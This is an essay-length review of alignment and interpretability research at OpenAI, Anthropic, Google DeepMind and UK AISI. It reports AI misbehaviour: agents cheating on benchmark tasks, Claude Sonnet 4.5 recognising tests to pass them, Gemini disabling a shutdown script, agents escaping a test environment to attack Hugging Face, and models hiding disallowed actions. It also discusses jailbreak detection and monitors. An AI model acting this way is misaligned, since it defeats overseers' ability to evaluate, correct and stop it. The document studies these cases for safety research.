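Even if the plan worked, a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. Its owner would have to decide how much to use it for each, and would have commercial reasons to favour capabilities.

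### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superhuman model. In December 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the difference the larger model, or student, had made up:

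performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none. The researchers hoped the student would do better than its supervisor because a large model may already be able to do the task and require only a rough indication of what its trainers want.

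| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Better, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10% | Still far from the ceiling |

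The improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, the researchers had the small model train a medium-sized one, which trained a larger one, and so on. This was a miniature version of OpenAI's plan to have each system help align the next. The method helped little on language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

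The poor result on preferences is the most worrying because RLHF relies on such predictions. The good result on language may also be too optimistic. GPT-4, the largest student, had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, and no such text will exist for superhuman tasks. Future models may also find human errors easier to imitate than these students found the errors of small models. The researchers held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks during development, but they repeatedly judged their methods against correct answers, which nobody will have when the work is beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept.

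### The end of the team and the missing computing power

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other groups. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

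A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. One person said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

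OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public post and said safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing and learning from experience, which Kahn took to mean less theoretical work on future systems.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people from a failed project may be quick to blame a lack of resources. But Leike made the same complaint publicly, under his own name, and OpenAI could have answered it by publishing a figure for the resources the team received. Some sources feared losing their jobs or company shares for speaking, so other staff with similar complaints may have kept quiet.

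The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team whether 20 percent meant that share every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered all work on aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' use of computing power might have counted toward it. The 20 percent was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that total had grown tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would have been 2 percent of the new total.

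The shortage of computing power is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities but weak evidence about the research plan. MIRI's leaders gave up on their research after years of work because they had lost faith in it. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had less than a quarter of its planned time and a fraction of the computing power it expected, so its closure does not show that automation would have failed. With full funding, the team could have tested more of the plan, but the funding itself would not have shown that the plan was sound.

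OpenAI also lost people who would have been hard to replace. Fortune (2024) reported that three of the researchers who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had left by August 2024.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI later disbanded two more teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and Mission Alignment in early 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but its job was rather different. It had seven members and promoted OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

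In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety researchers should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about new models. Critics said that a safety team that reports to research leaders has less power to delay a product.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who denied this. According to both accounts, OpenAI has divided the work by subject. Separate leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) also mentions a Wired report of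 a messy reorganisation of the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models.

Chen's argument is reasonable, since safety researchers can do more if they see a model early. But closeness to the research would not have been enough for Superalignment, which had to compete for chips every quarter even though its leader was the chief scientist.

### Can models do alignment research yet?

Leike went to Anthropic, which has since tested automated researchers on the same weak-to-strong problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small models on chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. The models and tasks differed from those in OpenAI's experiment, so this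 result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 80 percent.

The agents' best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer without using the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It had deliberately chosen a problem with a clear score, and it thinks that checking results, rather than generating ideas, may become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

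In a later study, Anthropic had Claude train models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. On deception it averaged 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

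The same study came closer to the original Superalignment plan when Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the two models were much closer in ability than people and a superintelligence would be, and the scores came from existing benchmarks. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 records of agents' work. It detected them mostly because the agents had written down what they were doing, which later models might not do.

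AI agents have done much worse at research that has no ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments.

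The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and spent less than half of their model budget. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

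The authors knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a tiny sample, although repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The AI reviewers' verdicts look promising for automated checking, but the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, so it may have recognised bad research or may simply reject everything.

Even with a clear score, agents may not find anything fundamentally new. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best models did far better than the rest, but every part of their winning methods resembled something already in the literature.

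The successes mostly came from improving known methods through many attempts that each took few resources. In Anthropic's work on flattery, 98 percent of Claude's proposals used one published technique. Such improvements could be very valuable if existing alignment methods are nearly good enough. If alignment needs a new idea, these experiments give less reason to expect current systems to find it. Kirgis and colleagues finished before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so their results may understate what agents can do.

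### OpenAI's new deadline

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI two goals: to have an AI system that could assist with research as well as an intern by September 2026, and to have a stronger AI researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the first goal by its own measurements. The "intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). It is due eight months after the deadline OpenAI gave the Superalignment team.

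In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an AI system specifically for alignment research. It now wants a general AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment. The company says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities and doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. It plans to keep working on alignment, monitoring and defences, and to slow down when necessary. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that any company has made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

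By August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own. People still did most of the high-level planning, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 3.1 figure covers all research without separating alignment from capabilities, so it can't show how far OpenAI has returned to its 2023 plan.

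OpenAI also published figures on how it reallocates computing power when safety rules change. In July it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI did not report how much went to alignment research.

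## Two interpretability teams that changed their goals

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team before anyone could tell whether the team's plan worked. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had several years to pursue theirs. Both wanted to fully understand how a trained network works, but both now give that aim lower priority than work that should help with safety sooner. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026.

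### Reading a network like a program

In 2021 Anthropic researchers compared interpreting a model to reverse-engineering software, in which a programmer recovers human-readable source code from the code a computer runs. They hoped the work would explain safety problems in current models and perhaps reveal those of future models in advance. testingthewaters (2026) quotes this passage in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and asks how much of that hope recent work has met.

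The obvious place to start was the neuron, a small unit in the network that computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which would prevent researchers from labelling each neuron with a single concept and then studying how they connect. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron is part of many patterns. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that Anthropic was concentrating on this obstacle to lay a foundation for everything else.

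The main tool for overcoming it was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that researchers train to take the first one's activations apart. It turns the list of activations at one point in the model, x, into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that are left:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. The entries f are called latents, and Google DeepMind trained some SAEs with about 131,000 of them. Training typically minimises a sum of two terms:

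reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers hoped that limiting the SAE to a few latents at a time would make each one represent a single concept. This would let them read any activation as a short list of concepts, including some they had not thought to look for.

Neither term measures whether the latents match the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test of four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true components were known. Three of the four found only 7 to 9 percent of the components, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

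### Google DeepMind tests its main tool

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. There is no list of a real language model's true concepts to check the latents against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on a useful task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. They published the results in early 2025.

The team compared two ways to recognise when a user is asking for help with something harmful, even if the user has added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. The simple method was to train a linear probe on labelled examples. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The other method used a probe given only a few of an SAE's latents. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. It expected the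 SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe restricted to a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The activations came from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one:

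| What the probe used | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the activations | About 0.002 lower than with the originals | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

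The SAEs therefore did worst where the team had expected them to do best. The last row suggests that this was partly because the reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting the latents, the researchers noticed that one for question marks separated the two sets of training prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental differences from the data, which also helped the linear probe. Without the SAE, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

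Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone was enough to change course, but other experiments supported the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets. The SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare with. Three of the paper's five authors later signed Google DeepMind's new strategy, so the paper is not fully independent evidence. Other groups reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour.

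However, Anthropic researchers found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. A reply to the steering result, listed on the Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone*, also argues that SAEs can beat simple methods.

The team also became less sure what its experiment had tested. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. The result is better evidence about how useful SAEs are than about whether models have clean concepts. The repeated failures were more persuasive, because if SAEs were a large step forward, people who wanted them to succeed should not have struggled so much to find tasks where they did.

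Google DeepMind's team stopped most of its basic research on SAEs, at least for a time, but kept using them to explore data and investigate puzzling behaviour. It also suggested the field had put too much effort into them.

### The pragmatic vision

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead choose problems that mattered for making AGI go well and suited its skills, whether or not the work looked like interpretability. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, summarising an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda had once dreamed of was "probably dead".

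The team thought its SAE research had gone slowly because it had measured the wrong thing. For months it had tried to get a better reconstruction from the same number of active latents. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error meant, or how small it had to be. The new method was supposed to prevent this. For a project with a definite goal, it works as follows:

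1. Start from a theory of change. For example, developers will need to find out how well aligned future models are.
2. Choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. Here it could be to stop models from behaving differently when they notice a test.
3. Find a proxy task for that goal, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model that shows it.
4. Try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a new method only after these have failed.

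A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. They should keep checking this, because a method can do well on the task without bringing them any closer. For example, a lie detector that recognises only a model's explicit statements that it is about to lie could score very well and be useless against a model that lies without announcing it.

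Curiosity-driven projects follow a looser version. Researchers start with a subject where discoveries are likely to matter, such as how models reason or why they deceive people. They explore freely for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that could test their idea. If they can't find one, they should usually move on, and they should extend the time limit no more than once.

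One such project compared a model trained to reason at length with the simpler model it was built from. The researchers noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. They guessed that the simpler model could already reconsider steps but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the simpler model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Although the task came after the discovery, it still tested the guess, because the combination could have performed no better than the simpler model alone.

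#### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The main example in Google DeepMind's argument comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical option in order to pass.

A small team under Jack Lindsey dealt with this by steering. To make a steering vector, researchers can run a model on two prompts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and take the difference between the activations. Subtracting that difference from the model's activations as it runs makes the model act less as though it were being tested. When the team did this with Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair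 of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it despite years of work on them.

The 8 percent result is strong evidence that the original 0 percent could not be trusted, and Anthropic needed to know that before releasing the model. It is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave in real use, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The vector could also have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour directly, although Nanda and colleagues doubt it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to commit blackmail, one of the behaviours under test.

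The example is better evidence for using simple methods than for starting from a proxy task. By Google DeepMind's own account, Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking an idea at the end but not very helpful during the research. Researchers studying the character that chatbots adopt spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of activations that seemed to control it. They then tested whether strengthening this pattern made a model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey thought that looking for a task at the beginning might have been fruitless.

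Google DeepMind regards Lindsey's team as a justified exception. The team is among the first to look inside each new Claude model, so it has plenty left to discover, and it is good at judging which leads to follow. Google DeepMind argues that researchers without these advantages need stricter limits.

The team's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates its method better. When the model was told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine the model's internals. The explanation may not cover every system, since the research group Palisade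 found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

#### Why the team wants results within ten years

The approach assumes that research should produce useful results within about ten years. Google DeepMind gives two reasons for this and says either alone would justify some of its approach. First, the team believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and that researchers move faster when they can tell whether each step worked, so it would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away. Second, AGI might arrive within two to five years, and work that is ready by then could have the most influence.

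The reason based on feedback applies more widely than the other because it does not depend on a forecast. It supports frequent testing but does not necessarily justify giving up on full understanding. The team accepts this and says ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, provided that people judge it by what it makes possible. Its recommendation is about what the next researcher should work on. Progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing, and models had begun to show behaviour worth studying immediately, such as cheating on tasks or pretending to be aligned.

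### Anthropic's change of priorities

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team previously aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. But most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern problems Anthropic already has.

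Most importantly, a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan something harmful without writing it down, a monitor has to examine its activations.

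Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining why often requires finding out what the model was representing internally when it acted. Finally, alignment training often fails to carry over to situations it doesn't cover, and the team wants to predict its effects.

A tool that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 shows how far this work has moved from SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original.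 An SAE also rebuilds activations, but it uses a list of latents instead of text that a person can read.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description might help rebuild the activation but include details that the model never represented, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods. Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text in some of its monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

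The team is keeping some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. In August, for example, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a single-layer network to find connections that do nothing useful and make the rest harder to read. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The team also still uses SAEs, which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called a valuable tool in the June *Circuits Updates*.

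### How the two decisions differ

Both teams found that partial understanding could be useful and that complete understanding was far away. They disagree about how much can be learned without looking inside a model. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn from a model's written reasoning, and they no longer thought that studying its internals was inherently more rigorous. A year later, Anthropic justified much of its interpretability work by saying it expected written reasoning to reveal less.

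These views are compatible because the models changed in between. Google DeepMind's rule is to start with the simplest method that works. If reading a model's reasoning stops working, researchers following that rule will return to the activations more often. The Gemini shutdown investigation was easy in 2025, but it might be much harder with a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

The time limits are also quite different. A five-year project with useful tests along the way fits within Google DeepMind's ten-year horizon, but not within Anthropic's 18 months. Anthropic has a good reason to hurry, because it expects its systems to speed up research soon. But it originally made its long-term bet on interpretability to distinguish a safe model from a very good deceiver, and the tools it can finish soonest may not solve that problem.

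Anthropic's move also weakens part of Google DeepMind's argument. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues called for more pragmatic work partly because they thought too few people were doing it, though they found this hard to judge. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number at 30 to 60 full-time staff. Now that Anthropic's team is moving in the same direction, an additional researcher might contribute more by working on the older goal.

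### Does important research start with a theory of change?

In the online discussion of the Google DeepMind strategy, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact. Ngo thought it nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would lead to, especially before they had the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might never have found those theories.

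David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, made a related case at a conference workshop that week. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered Nanda by comparing the present moment in interpretability to a change in Venetian glassmaking in the seventeenth century.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements. Shah thought that several methods that fall short of a deep theory of intelligence, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, could determine whether a catastrophe occurs. Ngo worried that engineering work can easily do harm and succeeds only if people get lucky, but did not claim that everyone would die without such a theory. Ngo considered interpretability and agent foundations almost the only parts of AI safety that were robustly good. Shah accepted that any particular project might backfire but expected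 the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

Famous discoveries are a biased sample, because nobody remembers the curious people who spent ten years on something that led nowhere. They show that requiring every project to have a theory of change would have excluded some extremely valuable work, but not how many researchers should be exempt or whether such discoveries would arrive in time. Another participant pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had also helped to create the danger from AI. Ngo answered that, with the rise of deep learning, researchers had paused their attempt to understand intelligence in favour of results that were easier to measure.

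Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team agree that somebody should do undirected research, though they disagree about how much the field needs. They think there is already too much, because it is the work many researchers most enjoy. They describe the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, after which a researcher can try another approach to the same problem. This makes the limit less restrictive than it first appears, but having to justify a project every two weeks will probably still change which projects researchers choose.

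### When the measure replaces the goal

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different criticism. It accepts the goal of reducing risk but distrusts the measurements, arguing that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores end up prioritising the scores. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which produce useful results, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the description may be invented.

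Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. The experiment also shows how the problem arises, because the colleagues had access to a collection of training documents, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, and could find the goal partly by searching the text well. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges this and doubts that the approach would work on a model that had developed a goal by itself.

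Another commenter gave an example about future models. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. This works well today, perhaps because models do not recognise the trick. A more capable model could learn to recognise it, and researchers could not predict this from good scores on current models. The commenter suggested training a model to know about the trick and testing the method on that model. Nanda's team is happy to use specially trained models to test a narrow prediction but prefers real ones for exploration, because a specially trained model may have peculiarities that appear nowhere else.

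Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original aim on practical grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives a personal opinion. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a value here and there, which requires many experiments and can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger. Gao argues that it should also be more durable, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working.

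Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can remove everything from a model except the parts that are supposed to explain a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour of a small model took more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. By 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the team had trained new models to be easy to understand. Gao says such models may never match the most advanced ones, but studying them could help researchers learn to interpret the advanced models. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures Gao knows of.

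One critic replied that no human could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changed the answer. The critic saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for a reasonably reliable explanation. A weaker form of Gao's argument still holds, because an explanation does not have to be complete to be more trustworthy than a score. The critic agreed that these projects belonged in the field's portfolio and were more likely to apply to very different future systems.

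### The 2026 findings on neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs because they believed neurons were too tangled to study directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this belief was largely mistaken. Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence for it. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found an image network in which a concept for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car concept there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network retrieves it, and knows of no other published example of the right kind.

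Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models both contributed to the difference. Many apparently unrelated functions have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

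The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might count these as separate jobs. Goodfire also has a stake in the answer, since its *on optimism for interpretability* sets out its belief that people can build frontier AI systems they understand.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is the same in both cases, though it would seem to have two functions if one looked only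 at the subjects that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

There may still be too many clean neurons to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In the model they tested, keeping just the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer raised prediction error by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in error across 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each piece of text. testingthewaters adds that nobody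 outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to their private designs, and that interpretability was originally meant to help with behaviour nobody expected. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not cover such behaviour.

These findings weaken the case against reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's experiments in 2025 showed that SAEs were disappointing, but if neurons were readable all along, SAEs may have been unnecessary, and their failure would be weaker evidence against reverse-engineering itself. However, to understand the whole program, researchers have to understand the connections as well as the neurons. Turner and colleagues explain that two components can have a strong connection even though they never act together on real text, which suggests a function that does not exist. Their study of such connections used a one-layer model, which is far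 simpler than Claude or Gemini.

Neurons have also had a mixed result on the kind of test that SAEs failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better at steering, roughly matching trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models. They also need no extra training, so other groups can repeat the experiments with little compute. Anthropic published its new priorities ten days after these results.

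## The UK AI Security Institute: dividing alignment into problems for other researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to pick problems for other people to work on, including specialists who have never worked on AI safety, whereas the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to decide what their own members should work on.

The institute is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes the institute as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

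### What a government institute can add

The institute prioritises work on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI makes worse. It also favours solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver.

Part of the institute's advantage comes from the bodies it works with. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre to decide which cyberattacks to test for, and with the Home Office and the police to decide which crimes to test for. These bodies know what real attackers do, and few companies or charities could get the same help. But some of the work is too sensitive to publish in full, so outsiders can't completely judge how the institute sets its priorities.

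A government can also bring rivals together. Geoffrey Irving, who led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and under-resourced.

The institute divides its research as follows:

| Work | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk research | What can AI models do, and how could that cause harm? | More than 80 automated tests of cyber skills |
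| Safeguards | Can people get round the protections against misuse? | Attacks on early versions of Anthropic's filters |
| Control | Could a developer contain a model that tried to cause harm? | Simulated company systems for testing monitors |
| Alignment | How can a developer build a model that doesn't try? | The debate sketch described below |

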